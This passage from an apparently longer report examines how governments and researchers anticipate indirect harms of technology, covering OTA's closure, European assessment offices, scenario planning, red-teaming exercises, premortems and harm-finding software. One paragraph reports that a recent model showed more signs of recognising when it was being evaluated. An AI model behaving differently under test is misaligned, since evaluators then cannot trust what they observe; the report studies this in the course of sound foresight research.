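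Others blame partisan hostility. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, though it also praised OTA's quality controls. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the disputed OTA study. They advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking OTA over the subject in 1988.

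Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, gave a third explanation in 2001. He said that OTA's reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions.

Members of Congress had complained about duplication since at least 1979, and slowness was probably the most frequent criticism of OTA. The change of majority, rather than either complaint, explains why OTA closed in 1995 and not earlier. Slowness may still have mattered, because an office whose reports arrive late has fewer grateful readers to defend it. The argument about duplication looks weakest in hindsight, since from 2002 Congress paid the General Accounting Office to build up the skills that OTA had supposedly duplicated.

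### European forms

In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Sclove counted 18 technology assessment agencies in Europe by 2010. In France and Finland, members of parliament carry out assessments themselves. Germany and the UK have offices that work for parliament, while the Dutch and Swiss bodies are outside parliament.

In 2011 the German parliament published a study by its technology assessment office of a power cut lasting weeks across a large part of the country. The office's analysts traced how the failure would spread through telephones, petrol pumps, water, food supplies and hospitals. They concluded that within days the authorities would be unable to guarantee people the essentials of life, and emergency planners have since used the study as a reference. A power cut is a malfunction, so the resulting harm is not indirect in the sense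 used here, but the study shows that a parliamentary office can trace effects across several kinds of shared infrastructure.

Denmark gave ordinary citizens a larger part in technology assessment. In the late 1980s the Danish Board of Technology, which served parliament, developed the consensus conference. For each conference, the board recruited about 15 people with no special knowledge of the subject, who spent two weekends reading and writing questions. They then questioned experts in public for two days and wrote a report. The experts could correct factual errors but not comment on the conclusions. Several other countries, including the Netherlands, adapted the format.

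Sclove reports that these conferences influenced a Danish law limiting the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance. They warned of an indirect harm, since even a genetic test that works perfectly can leave people worse off if employers and insurers turn away those with unfavourable results. People might then avoid tests that could help them. It is less clear how much the conferences contributed to the law, because countries can reach the same policy without them. The United States, for example, restricted genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers in 2008, when it had neither OTA nor a Danish-style board. In 2012 Denmark ended the board's status as a public body, and it continued as a foundation.

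Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers developed, is one response to the Collingridge dilemma. It tries to alter a design while engineers are still working on it. Analysts bring developers together with companies, regulators and likely users, and feed what they learn back into the design. In the 2000s a team led by Arie Rip at the University of Twente used this approach in NanoNed, a Dutch nanotechnology research programme. The team wrote scenarios of how these groups might respond to one another, and discussed them in workshops with people developing devices such as "lab-on-a-chip" medical tests.

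That comes close to predicting a chain of adaptations before it starts. But the workshops mainly changed how participants thought about their choices, and there is much less evidence that they changed any device. A Danish consensus conference in 1992 may have had more effect on a developer. Citizens there objected to engineering animals to withstand factory farming, but supported genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. According to Sclove, the biotechnology company Novo Nordisk then re-evaluated its research strategy.

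Sclove treats the years after 1995 as a natural experiment, since Europe kept its assessment agencies and the United States closed OTA. He credits European assessment with contributing to stricter rules on chemicals and more caution about genetically modified food. Assessment may have helped, but Europe and the United States differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't show how much.

### Assessments of AI

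The Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, is Congress's auditor. It published its first technology assessment in 2002, on using fingerprints and other biometrics for border security, and had completed 16 by April 2020. In 2019 it created a science and technology team of 49 people, which it planned to expand to as many as 140.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) assesses the environmental and human effects of generative AI, which produces text or images. GAO cited an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used about 4% of US electricity in 2022 and could use 6% in 2026. GAO could not say how much of this electricity use was due to generative AI, because companies generally don't report the details. On human effects, it highlighted five risks and challenges, including unsafe outputs, and warned that generative AI could displace workers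 and help spread false information. It added that definite statements were difficult to make because the technology was changing fast and developers kept key technical information private.

Like OTA, GAO offered policymakers options: ask companies for better data, encourage more efficient models and equipment, promote existing frameworks for managing AI risks, develop shared standards, or carry on as before. Each had drawbacks, such as companies' reluctance to release information they consider proprietary. Naming a risk such as job loss meets only the first part of the standard for a good warning. The call for data may be more useful than the list of risks, because nobody can follow a chain of adaptation in the electricity market without knowing how much power AI uses.

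European parliaments have also studied AI. The European Parliament's technology assessment panel set up a Centre for Artificial Intelligence at the end of 2019. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, the German parliament's office published a paper explaining how ChatGPT and similar language models work and discussing their possible effects, including in schools.

Some members of Congress want to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office simply by funding it. The House approved $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final budget left it out. In October 2026 a bipartisan group announced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology, according to Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Will (2026), in *Another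 bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, describes the bill as a new attempt to resurrect OTA and help lawmakers deal with AI. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Are such offices too slow for AI?

Senators Edward Markey and Gary Peters requested the GAO report. In *Senator Markey Applauds GAO’s Report on the Environmental Impacts* (2025), a press release from the week after the report's publication, Markey says they had written to GAO "nearly two years ago". Other assessments took much less time.

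| Assessment | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OTA, the 18 reports reviewed in 1993 | 26 months on average, ranging from 6 to over 36 |
| OTA, *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy* | 15 months |
| GAO, biometrics for border security | about a year |
| GAO, generative AI | nearly 2 years |
| Consensus conferences and similar methods | typically 2 to 12 months |
| German office, ChatGPT | under 5 months from ChatGPT's release |

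A description of AI's abilities written at the start of GAO's two-year study would have been badly out of date by the end. When the senators wrote to GAO in 2023, most people used generative AI to answer questions or produce text and pictures. By the time the report appeared, companies were selling agents that could carry out tasks on a user's computer.

Assessing indirect harm depends less on such descriptions, though. In the hiring example, an analyst needs to know how many applications a recruiter can read, how much effort it takes to send another one, and whether the law lets employers use software to reject applicants. The effort may fall when a better chatbot comes out, but the recruiter's reading speed and the law do not change with each new model. An office could study those two in advance and update only the part about AI. Speed matters more when people adapt within months, as students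 did when they began using ChatGPT for homework. In such cases, a short paper like the German one, even if it misses some effects, is more useful than a thorough report two years later.

Delays before and after a study can matter as much as the time the study takes. OTA usually waited for a committee to ask, and GAO's study of generative AI also began with a request, so work may not start until a politician has noticed a problem. Congress can also take years to act on the findings. If a study takes two years and a law follows five years later, finishing the study in six months would cut the total from seven years to five and a half. An office that watched for early signs of adaptation could save more time by starting sooner. The Federation of American Scientists, which argues for rebuilding OTA in *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), hopes that a well-designed office would become the first place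 members look to learn about coming issues, and that they would bring their questions early.

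## Scenario planning and maps of consequences

Scenario planning suits an assessment office that hopes to warn politicians early, because the office has to start before anyone knows how people will respond to a technology. A scenario describes one possible future and the events that could lead to it from the present. Scenario planners usually describe several futures without assigning them probabilities, whereas forecasters state how likely an event is. Kahn and Wiener's list consisted of forecasts, so its mixed record does not show how well scenario planning works.

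A detailed scenario will almost certainly turn out wrong in some respect, because its steps are unlikely to all happen even if each one is likely. Planners accept this because they use scenarios to test decisions, and a plan that works tolerably in four different futures is safer than one that works only in the expected future. Pérez-Ortiz (2024) also argues in *From Prediction to Foresight* that predictions present the future as fixed and leave little room to shape it. This criticism is fair for an unconditional prediction such as "AI will ruin recruitment", but not for a conditional forecast.

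### Building a set of scenarios

Planners start with a focal question, ideally a decision that somebody has to make. Suppose a labour ministry must choose between auditing the software that employers use to screen applicants and building a public job-matching service. The planners list the forces that will drive hiring over the next five years, such as the price of chatbots, unemployment, recruiters' workloads and discrimination law. They set aside what they feel sure about, here that chatbots will stay cheap and that recruiters will read at about the same speed as now. They then pick two critical uncertainties from the rest, the ones that matter most to the decision and are hardest to predict. One might be whether applying stays effortless or employers start demanding a supervised test. The other might be whether the law lets software reject people without a human check. Combining the two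 possible outcomes of each uncertainty gives four futures.

| | Software may reject people alone | A person must check every rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Applying stays effortless | Employers filter huge numbers by software, and people with unusual careers drop out unseen | Backlogs grow, so employers stop advertising and hire people they know |
| Applying takes a supervised test | Applications fall, and people who cannot spare a day for the test lose out | Hiring looks much as it did before chatbots, but takes longer |

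In the top right-hand future, a rule written to protect applicants leads swamped employers to stop advertising jobs, which hurts people without connections. This would probably surprise a ministry that worried only about biased software. The planners find this indirect harm by asking how employers would adapt to the rule.

The planners then choose signposts, observable signs that a particular future is arriving. A rise in applications per vacancy would point to the top row, and a fall in the share of jobs that employers advertise would point to the right-hand side of that row. Finally, the planners test the decision in each future. Audits help if software rejects applicants, but not if employers hire people they know. A matching service that capped each person's applications could help in both top-row futures, so it seems more robust. Some organisations also act out the futures in tabletop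 exercises.

Building scenarios from only two uncertainties keeps the work manageable but leaves out anything that depends on a third. For example, if unemployment doubled, all four scenarios would change. Whoever picks the two uncertainties also decides which harms the group is likely to notice. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, quote the foresight scholar Cynthia Selin as saying that scenarios are "always selective and political".

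### Shell and the oil crisis

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, most of the industry planned for steady growth and cheap oil. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, planners at Shell, doubted that these conditions could last. Their first scenarios, in 1971, simply combined the obvious uncertainties, and managers found little in them to act on.

The planners then studied the oil-exporting countries one at a time. Iran could spend everything it earned, but its reserves were limited. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but already earned about as much as it could usefully spend. No major exporter had both plenty of oil and a pressing need for more income, so the countries able to pump more had good reason to leave oil in the ground. In 1972 Wack told Shell's managers that oil would stay cheap only if several unlikely things happened together, and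 that low prices could end by about 1975. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers cut their output, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

This was very good work by the standard this report uses for warnings, because Wack's team named the effect, the mechanism and the rough date, and told people who could act. They made the forecast by asking how governments would respond to their own oil wealth, which is how one would trace a chain of adaptation.

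The warning's effect is much less certain. Wack described the work in two articles for the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, and his account is more modest than the legend. He wrote that many managers followed the argument in 1972 but did not change their decisions. He saw the main benefit after the crisis began, when Shell understood sooner than its rivals that demand would stop growing and that it needed fewer new refineries. Shell did gain ground on other oil companies over the following decade, but most of the evidence linking this to scenarios comes from people who ran them, and nobody can observe how Shell would have done without them. Shell also made costly mistakes in those years, including a nuclear reactor venture with Gulf Oil. Others saw the danger too, including James Akins, an oil expert at the US State Department, who published a warning in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973.

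### The futures wheel

Jerome Glenn devised the futures wheel in 1971. It is a simple way to draw the order in which people respond to one another, which a grid of four futures does not show. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes the procedure. A group writes a trend in the middle of a page and asks what happens next. Members add a consequence to the first ring only if all of them find it plausible. They then ask the same question about each consequence in the first ring to fill a second, and about each consequence in the second to fill a third.

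A group that stops at three rings will miss the end of a longer chain of consequences. In 1944, for example, a group might have written "the government links the cities by highway" in the middle of its map. The first ring could include people driving into town from farther away, the second families buying houses outside the city, and the third shops and employers following them. The harm to households without a car would come in a fourth ring. This example relies on hindsight, and someone in the group could have asked about those households anyway.

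Adding rings beyond the third soon becomes impractical. If each entry has four consequences, the first three rings hold 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 entries, and a fourth adds 256. A group with one afternoon will follow only the branches it finds interesting. Requiring everyone to agree keeps out nonsense, but it also lets one sceptic veto a consequence that only a specialist can foresee. The wheel also branches only outwards, while people's responses often loop back, so someone has to notice these loops and draw the arrows by hand. For example, screening software leads applicants to send even more applications, which gives employers another reason to buy the software.

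### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s, makes loops and probabilities easier to handle. Experts estimate the probability of each event on a list, and then how that probability changes if another event does or does not happen. The analyst checks whether the estimates are consistent with each other.

Let A be the event that applications per vacancy triple within five years, and B the event that most large employers let software reject applicants unseen. A panel puts the probability of A at 0.4. It thinks B has a probability of 0.6 if A happens and 0.1 if it does not. The probability of B then has to be

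P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

If the same experts had earlier given B a probability of 0.5, their estimates were inconsistent. To keep the 0.5, they would have to either raise A from 0.4 to 0.8 or revise their conditional estimates of how employers behave. Either way, they have to say which belief they would give up and why.

The same figures can help in deciding what to monitor. A and B happen together with probability 0.24, so if B occurs, the probability of A is 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.8. The figures can also be used to compare remedies roughly. Halving the chance of the flood of applications, to 0.2, lowers the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.20. Halving the chance that employers respond to a flood with automatic rejection, to 0.3, lowers it to 0.18.

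The comparison of remedies is valid only if the conditional estimates describe causes. They may not if a recession both increases applications and makes employers cut their recruitment staff. The number of estimates also grows quickly with the number of events. Ten events need 90 estimates, one for each ordered pair, so analysts usually run thousands of simulations in which a computer decides whether one event happens, adjusts the probabilities of the others and moves on to the next. The simulations don't make the original guesses more accurate, and a panel's estimates can be consistent with one another and still be wrong.

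### Evidence from workshops

Researchers have taken up scenarios faster than they have tested them. Barnett and colleagues found 59 computing papers from 2015 to early 2025 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. The annual number rose from an average of two in 2015–2020 to 15 in 2024. The scenarios had five main purposes: learning what people need and value, helping marginalised groups imagine technology, provoking ethical reflection, anticipating threats, and exploring reactions to products before launch. The five did not include checking old scenarios against later events.

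In the summer of 2025, Govers and colleagues ran an experiment on the quality of ideas. They held ten workshops with 54 people, who listed the benefits and risks of an AI product and ways to reduce the risks. Some teams used the futures wheel, some used empathy mapping, in which people imagine what a particular person affected by the product sees, hears, thinks and feels, and the rest brainstormed freely. Half the teams had an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that could give hints, refine and group ideas, and find real incidents.

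Six teams considered a companion chatbot, and the two structured methods clearly beat free brainstorming. The researchers therefore used only the structured methods with the remaining four teams, which considered a system for allocating kidneys to transplant patients.

For the chatbot, teams produced 242 ideas with AI help and 163 without it. Raters also found the AI-assisted ideas somewhat better, giving risks an average plausibility score of 3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for those produced without AI. Scores for uniqueness hardly differed. For kidney allocation, AI help made little difference to most ratings, although raters found the risks more specific to the product and the proposed remedies slightly more effective. The paper reports a 22% increase in kidney ideas, but its counts of 138 with AI help and 98 without imply 41%.

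The design works out to one team for each combination of product, method and AI help, so an unusually talkative or well-informed team could account for part of any difference. The raters worked in law or AI engineering, which is a doubtful qualification for judging kidney allocation. GPT-4.1 is far behind the models of late 2026, so the weak result for kidneys may already be out of date.

More importantly, the raters judged whether a risk sounded plausible, severe or unique, but nobody checked whether it happened. A later study could compare each team's list with the incidents that companion chatbots go on to cause. It would probably find that some dull ideas deserved higher ratings than some imaginative ones.

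The risks participants thought of themselves tended to be more systemic and longer-term than the AI's suggestions, which mostly concerned what the model could or could not do. If that holds for newer models, AI help could produce plenty of suggestions while drawing attention away from chains of adaptation. Participants who assessed the chatbot with AI help also felt less anxious about it and more willing to recommend it. The researchers count this as a benefit, but in an exercise meant to find harm it could equally be a warning sign, especially as one participant noticed that people became less critical of the tool when time was short.

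### The British scenarios for AI in 2030

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built five scenarios for AI in 2030 to inform the country's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), its staff and more than 70 experts grouped 27 uncertain factors into five: capability, access, safety, use and international cooperation. They set two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other, much as in cross-impact analysis but without numbers, and discarded combinations that made no sense. Experts then voted for five of the remaining 13, looking for a diverse and interesting set, so the vote could easily have excluded a harmful but dull future.

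The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) described five scenarios. In the first, powerful open-source systems cause accidents and attacks. In the second, narrow but reliable AI puts people out of work. In the third, criminals exploit many moderately capable systems. In the fourth, a company releases something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In the fifth, AI falls short of expectations. GO-Science assumed no new action by the British government so that officials could test policies against each future. That assumption is sensible, but it leaves out how one of the main actors would adapt.

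For each scenario, the team listed turning points for 2025, 15 in all. The document is dated January 2024, and GO-Science did the expert work for a companion paper between April and September 2023. But the scenarios were published only in April 2025, after some of the 2025 events, so comparing them with events is a fair test only if the January 2024 date is right. The table compares seven of the turning points with events, drawing mainly on GO-Science's own revision, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

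| Imagined for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Authoritarian states' AI services sell worldwide on price and ability | Yes. China's DeepSeek released a cheaply trained rival in January 2025, and China now leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| Conflict cuts off advanced chips from a key manufacturer | No. Taiwan's factories kept supplying them |
| A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems | No. They kept building general ones, and the largest technology firms more than doubled capital spending between 2023 and 2025 |
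| A breakthrough in design calms fears that progress is stalling | Roughly. Models learned to reason through a problem before answering |
| An "AI bust" causes a brief financial crisis | No. Outside funding for AI companies more than tripled in 2025 |
| A medical breakthrough turns the public in favour of AI | No such swing. Opinion stayed divided |
| Firms that equip workers with AI do better than firms that cut jobs | Unclear. Workers gained speed on many tasks, but effects on whole firms remain uncertain |

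Judged generously, about a third of the 15 predictions were right. That isn't a bad score, because the scenarios contradict one another and could not all come true. The prediction about authoritarian states is impressive because GO-Science described the mechanism as well as the effect. It expected low prices to win customers even while many people stayed wary.

The range of the scenarios is a better test, and the set did less well on it. In the scenario where AI disappoints, it still struggles with multi-step tasks in 2030 and usually needs close supervision. GO-Science's revision cites the research group METR, which found that the best models could complete, about half the time, software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models had far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology. Within about three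 years, AI had passed the low end of a range meant to last until 2030. In the revised set, even the lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than those of 2026.

Some features of the most advanced scenario also arrived early. In that scenario, evaluators around 2030 could not tell whether a system was behaving well or had recognised a test. OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol" (November 2026), reports that the company's newest model already showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. Business use grew more slowly. The 2026 revision reports that only about one in four British firms used AI, and that fewer than a third of employees at those firms did.

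The scenario about work comes closest to a warning of indirect harm. In it, AI systems perform as their owners intend, firms adopt them because labour is expensive, and unemployment and poverty rise. GO-Science concluded that governments must look beyond misuse and the control of AI systems. The scenario specifies an effect, a mechanism, a date and the sectors most at risk, including accounting, taxis and freight, but not the number of jobs lost. It is too early to judge its accuracy. By mid-2026 hiring had slowed more in entry-level and AI-exposed jobs, but there was little firm evidence that AI was the cause.

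GO-Science's scenarios show how a team can foresee an effect of AI companions but misjudge its likelihood. In 2023, the team described a future in which people become less sociable because AI meets their social needs, but classed it as a "wildcard", meaning possible but unlikely by 2030. Anyone who used only the five main scenarios for planning would have missed it. In GO-Science's 2026 set, many young people depend on AI for friendship and romance even in the mildest scenario. The new set still has a gap, which the office acknowledges: its main uncertainties do not explicitly focus on AI's effects on society. The office advises policymakers to develop those themselves.

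### Can scenarios fail?

GO-Science says its scenarios are not predictions and that the real future will contain elements of each. A critic can fairly object that such a set can never be wrong, because whatever happens will resemble something in one of the five scenarios.

The critic is right about scenarios that make no claims events could contradict, but GO-Science did make such claims. Its range for AI's abilities began too low, which is a failure even if nobody called the range a prediction. Its experts' judgements about which outcomes belong together can also be wrong. They thought very capable AI would fit best with a few companies tightly controlling access. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" that the best downloadable model was only about three months behind the best closed ones. The experts' judgement looks weaker now, but the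 scenarios still covered this outcome because one of them included capable open systems.

Scenarios can also fail to be useful. Some of GO-Science's advice, such as improving skills and cooperating internationally, would suit almost any future and could have been given without scenarios. Its advice to make developers design ways of recalling a dangerous model before society depends on it is more specific and follows from a particular scenario. GO-Science reports that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios. This shows demand, but it is harder to show that the scenarios changed a decision.

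In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around a single date. They found that AGI forecasts have moved earlier across several methods, but that few have resolved, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of work. Framing a question differently can move such answers by 10 to 15 years, so the dates deserve little trust. The 69-year gap still suggests that respondents expected firms and institutions to adapt far more slowly than the technology improved.

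Sarma and colleagues also propose triggers, which are signposts precise enough to force a review. They say planners should abandon the assumptions behind slower futures if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The research group Epoch AI reported evidence in April 2026 that AI could already do some coding tasks of that length. On the second trigger, Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

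The labour ministry could do the same for hiring, for example by committing to reopen its decision if applications per vacancy double or if the share of jobs that employers advertise falls by a fifth. If it also recorded, before the exercise began, what it would have decided without scenarios, it could later check whether the scenarios had changed its decision and whether the change had helped.

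## Red-teaming for second-order effects

The labour ministry's planners had to guess how employers would behave when swamped. They could instead ask employers, or people playing employers, to decide what to do, and have the other participants respond to those decisions. This is second-order red-teaming, and it differs from the red-teaming AI companies already do.

In ordinary red-teaming, testers attack one system and look for bad outputs, such as a chatbot's instructions for making a poison or someone's private data. The developer then trains the model to refuse such requests. This works because testers can see each failure in the system's answers. But if a tool writes job application letters that are all truthful, polite and suited to the job, testers will find nothing wrong. The harm comes from the number of letters and how employers respond to it, and testing individual letters gives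 the same result however many people use the tool.

### How to run the exercise

The organisers start by assuming that the product works and that nearly everyone uses it. They assign players to the groups that will have to adapt, such as competitors, employers, publishers, schools and regulators, and tell each player what its group wants and what resources it has. Each player then chooses whatever serves its group best, given what the others are doing. The organisers update the conditions and start another round. Players may not break the law and the software never fails, so any harm that appears comes from adaptation. After a few rounds, the participants trace the sequence of responses backwards and record who could have prevented each one, and what that would have required.

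In a red-team exercise, the person playing the employers acts in their interests, and nobody can veto her choice. A futures wheel also traces consequences outwards, but one group imagines everybody's reactions and has to agree on them. The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for the US government during the Cold War, remarked that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Other players can think of some of them.

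In one round for the application-writing tool, with invented numbers, each vacancy attracts 100 applications before the tool is introduced. A recruiter spends six minutes on each application, or ten hours per vacancy.

| Player | Best response | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | A letter takes ten minutes instead of an hour, so they apply for three times as many jobs | Each vacancy attracts 300 applications, which would take 30 hours to read |
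| Employers | They still have only ten hours, so they buy software that picks 100 applications | Nobody reads the other 200 |
| The tool's maker | A rival promises letters that get past the software, so it does the same | Letters become alike and tell employers little |
| University careers offices | They teach every student to use the tool | People who write their own letters fall behind |
| The regulator | It orders audits of the software for racial and sex bias | The software passes, and the number of applications stays the same |

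In the second round, the employers can no longer learn much from letters, so they set the software to look for people who have already held the same job title. A nurse retraining as an accountant now gets no interviews, whether or not she used the tool.

The group then looks for a step in this chain that someone could prevent. The tool's maker could limit each user to a few letters a week, but its customers would leave for a rival without a limit. An employer who read every application would pay for 20 extra hours per vacancy while its competitors did not. A large job board is better placed because it deals with many applicants and employers. If it capped applications per person at the old number, each vacancy would again attract about 100 applications. The group should play another round with this cap, since applicants might open second accounts and employers might advertise elsewhere.

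The red team has identified a remedy and someone who could carry it out, but it has not shown that the harm is likely. If applicants sent only 20% more applications, recruiters would need two more hours per vacancy and might never buy the software. The tripling is therefore the first assumption to check against real data.

### Premortems and tabletop exercises

Most of the evidence comes from related techniques, of which the premortem is the best studied. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes it as the opposite of a postmortem. The team assumes that its project has already failed and asks what went wrong. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep quiet out of politeness. They then read out their reasons one at a time, and the manager uses the list to improve the plan.

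Klein cites a 1989 experiment as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. In *The premortem*, Collins points out that participants gave about 30% more reasons, but the experiment did not assess the quality of those reasons. He also describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a swine flu lockdown. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did.

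The other experiment, by Gallop and Bischoff in 2016, is more informative about finding harms. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, working in teams, 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams ran a premortem and others brainstormed. Expert judges who did not know which method each team had used found more creative and plausible risks in the premortem teams' work. The exercise was based on a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at identifying serious risks that the project had missed. Few studies of this kind check people's answers against events. But a torpedo project is much simpler than a labour market, and its own managers could deal with most of its risks.

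*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) describes four studies in which a total of 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced their overconfidence but led them to blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to try to improve their results. This could be a serious problem when anticipating indirect harms, because other people's choices really are part of the cause. The maker of the application tool could truthfully blame employers for buying the software and applicants for sending too many letters, and leave the tool unchanged.

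A premortem for indirect harm also needs a different starting point, because the product may succeed and still harm other people. The leader might announce that the tool has sold well for five years but hiring has become worse, then ask what happened.

Tabletop exercises on advanced AI come closer to second-order red-teaming because players respond to one another. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies over several turns while facilitators work out the results of their decisions. In 2024 Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues described what facilitators had learned from 43 games over four years. Races to develop AI often destabilised the game world, and players reached international agreements that then came under strain. The account rests on the facilitators' experience and has no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the game's rules produced this pattern.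 Because players mainly represent governments and AI developers, the game also reveals little about how schools or employers would adapt.

### Software that suggests harms

A product team without time for role-play can use software to list possible harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) made a grid of the people a system might affect and the mistakes it might make. For each combination, online workers and GPT-3, an early language model, completed a short story about how the person might be harmed. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to build a searchable catalogue of about 5,700 harmful consequences from articles about technology. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) adds a panel to the software in which developers write instructions for AI models. The panel shows related news reports and suggests possible uses, the people affected and the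 harms to them. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) searches 2,034 past AI incidents for those most relevant to a new product.

| Study | People | Comparison | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, AHA! | 98 online workers, and 9 professionals in interviews | Workers and GPT-3 together, against either alone | In hiring, 13.6 kinds of harm per affected group, against about 11 |
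| Pang and colleagues, BLIP | 9 computer scientists, and 6 in a follow-up | Memory, then a web search, then BLIP | 7.0 further consequences, after 6.1 from memory and 3.9 from searching |
| Wang and colleagues, Farsight | 42 Google staff, 28 of whom used both the tool and a guide | Farsight, or a simpler version, against existing written guides | About 4 more harms per person, but not likelier or graver ones |
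| Tang and colleagues, RiskLens | 21 people familiar with AI | Their own risk plans before and after using it | Higher self-ratings on all 11 measures |

The studies of AHA!, BLIP and Farsight are now mainly of historical interest, since a current model could probably write a better list of harms than any of them without special software. They show that such tools make lists longer, but are much weaker evidence that the tools make lists better. In the AHA! study, the combined list drew on about twice as many answers as either source alone, so it would probably have been more varied anyway. Participants always used BLIP last, when they had run out of ideas, which made the test harder. But they were also reading a catalogue of harms while they wrote, so the result partly measures what was in the catalogue.

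Farsight's evaluation had the strongest design, with random assignment and raters who did not know which tool had been used to identify each potential harm. Seven raters scored 989 harms for likelihood and severity, but they agreed only slightly more often than chance, so the scores are too noisy to settle whether the extra harms identified with Farsight were worth identifying.

The RiskLens study had no control group, so users' plans may have improved simply because they spent longer thinking about them. In a separate test, the AI model GPT-4o compared incidents chosen by RiskLens with those found by a search for similar text, and rated the RiskLens incidents better in 86.2% of 246 comparisons. RiskLens had been trained on GPT-4o's own ratings, which probably raised its score, although a human judge agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of a sample of 50. Nobody has compared RiskLens with Farsight or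 AHA!.

These tools also have limited coverage of indirect harm. Every story in AHA!'s grid begins with a mistake, such as software wrongly rejecting an applicant, so the grid excludes problems caused by large numbers of good letters. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out harms from systems working as intended. ECHO, a later method by Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, has a similar limitation because it starts from biases in an AI system.

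Farsight does better, as more people considered what the researchers call "cascading harms" after using it. These include harms that occur when the AI works as expected, such as pupils using it to cheat, but also harms that follow from errors. When the tool suggested that pupils without a maths tutoring app might feel left behind, some participants objected to counting harm to people who don't use the product. By that reasoning, a car company could have ignored the effects of cars on households without one.

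One RiskLens user asked for a diagram showing how a failure spreads until it does damage. Tang and colleagues expanded the tool's records to include how quickly and widely harms spread, but they have not built the diagram. It would be the most useful addition for tracing a chain of adaptation.

### Coverage without probability

All these methods can be defended as ways to identify more possible harms, even though the stories they produce don't show how likely each harm is. Forecasters can estimate probabilities later, but only for harms that somebody has thought of. In the earlier example of ten independent chains, an analyst who had thought of only three had a 0.85 chance of being surprised by at least one of the other seven. If an exercise raised the number to eight, that chance would fall to about 0.42.

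That is a good reason to run the exercise, but long lists are slow to review. AHA! produced 4,113 harms for five systems, an average of more than 800 each. A reviewer who spent a minute on each harm would need nearly 14 hours for one system, and would face much the same problem as the employer with 300 applications. One professional interviewed by Buçinca and colleagues worried that filtering the list would become the real work. Asking experts to rank the harms may not help much if they agree as little as Farsight's raters did. It would probably be more useful to begin with early links that many chains share and links that somebody could break.

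A long list of harms can also be narrower than it looks, because organisers tend to recruit people who share their assumptions. An engineer playing a recruiter may not know what recruiters do when they are overwhelmed. Tantalaki and colleagues note that experts can narrow the range of harms considered, and ordinary people may notice everyday consequences that experts miss. Inviting real recruiters and job seekers would help, provided the organisers do not overrule them.

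Language models have a different weakness. They tend to suggest harms people have already written about, so a current model would easily produce the hiring example, which has been widely discussed. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* proposes training them on news coverage, partly because experts may overlook AI's effects on social behaviour and policy. This training widens the range of harms the models suggest, but newspapers mostly report harms that have already begun. A similar tool in 1944 would have found many reports of road accidents but probably none of families stranded because they had no car.

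The best measure of coverage would be the share of later harms that appeared on the original list. Gallop and Bischoff could make a similar check because their torpedo project was already over. Outsiders rarely have such a list for AI products, because developers often publish the results of ordinary red-teaming but seldom publish how they expected employers or schools to adapt. Publishing the list could help competitors or someone suing the company over a harm it had foreseen, but the company could still give a regulator a sealed, dated copy to open five years later.

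## Models of how people and firms respond

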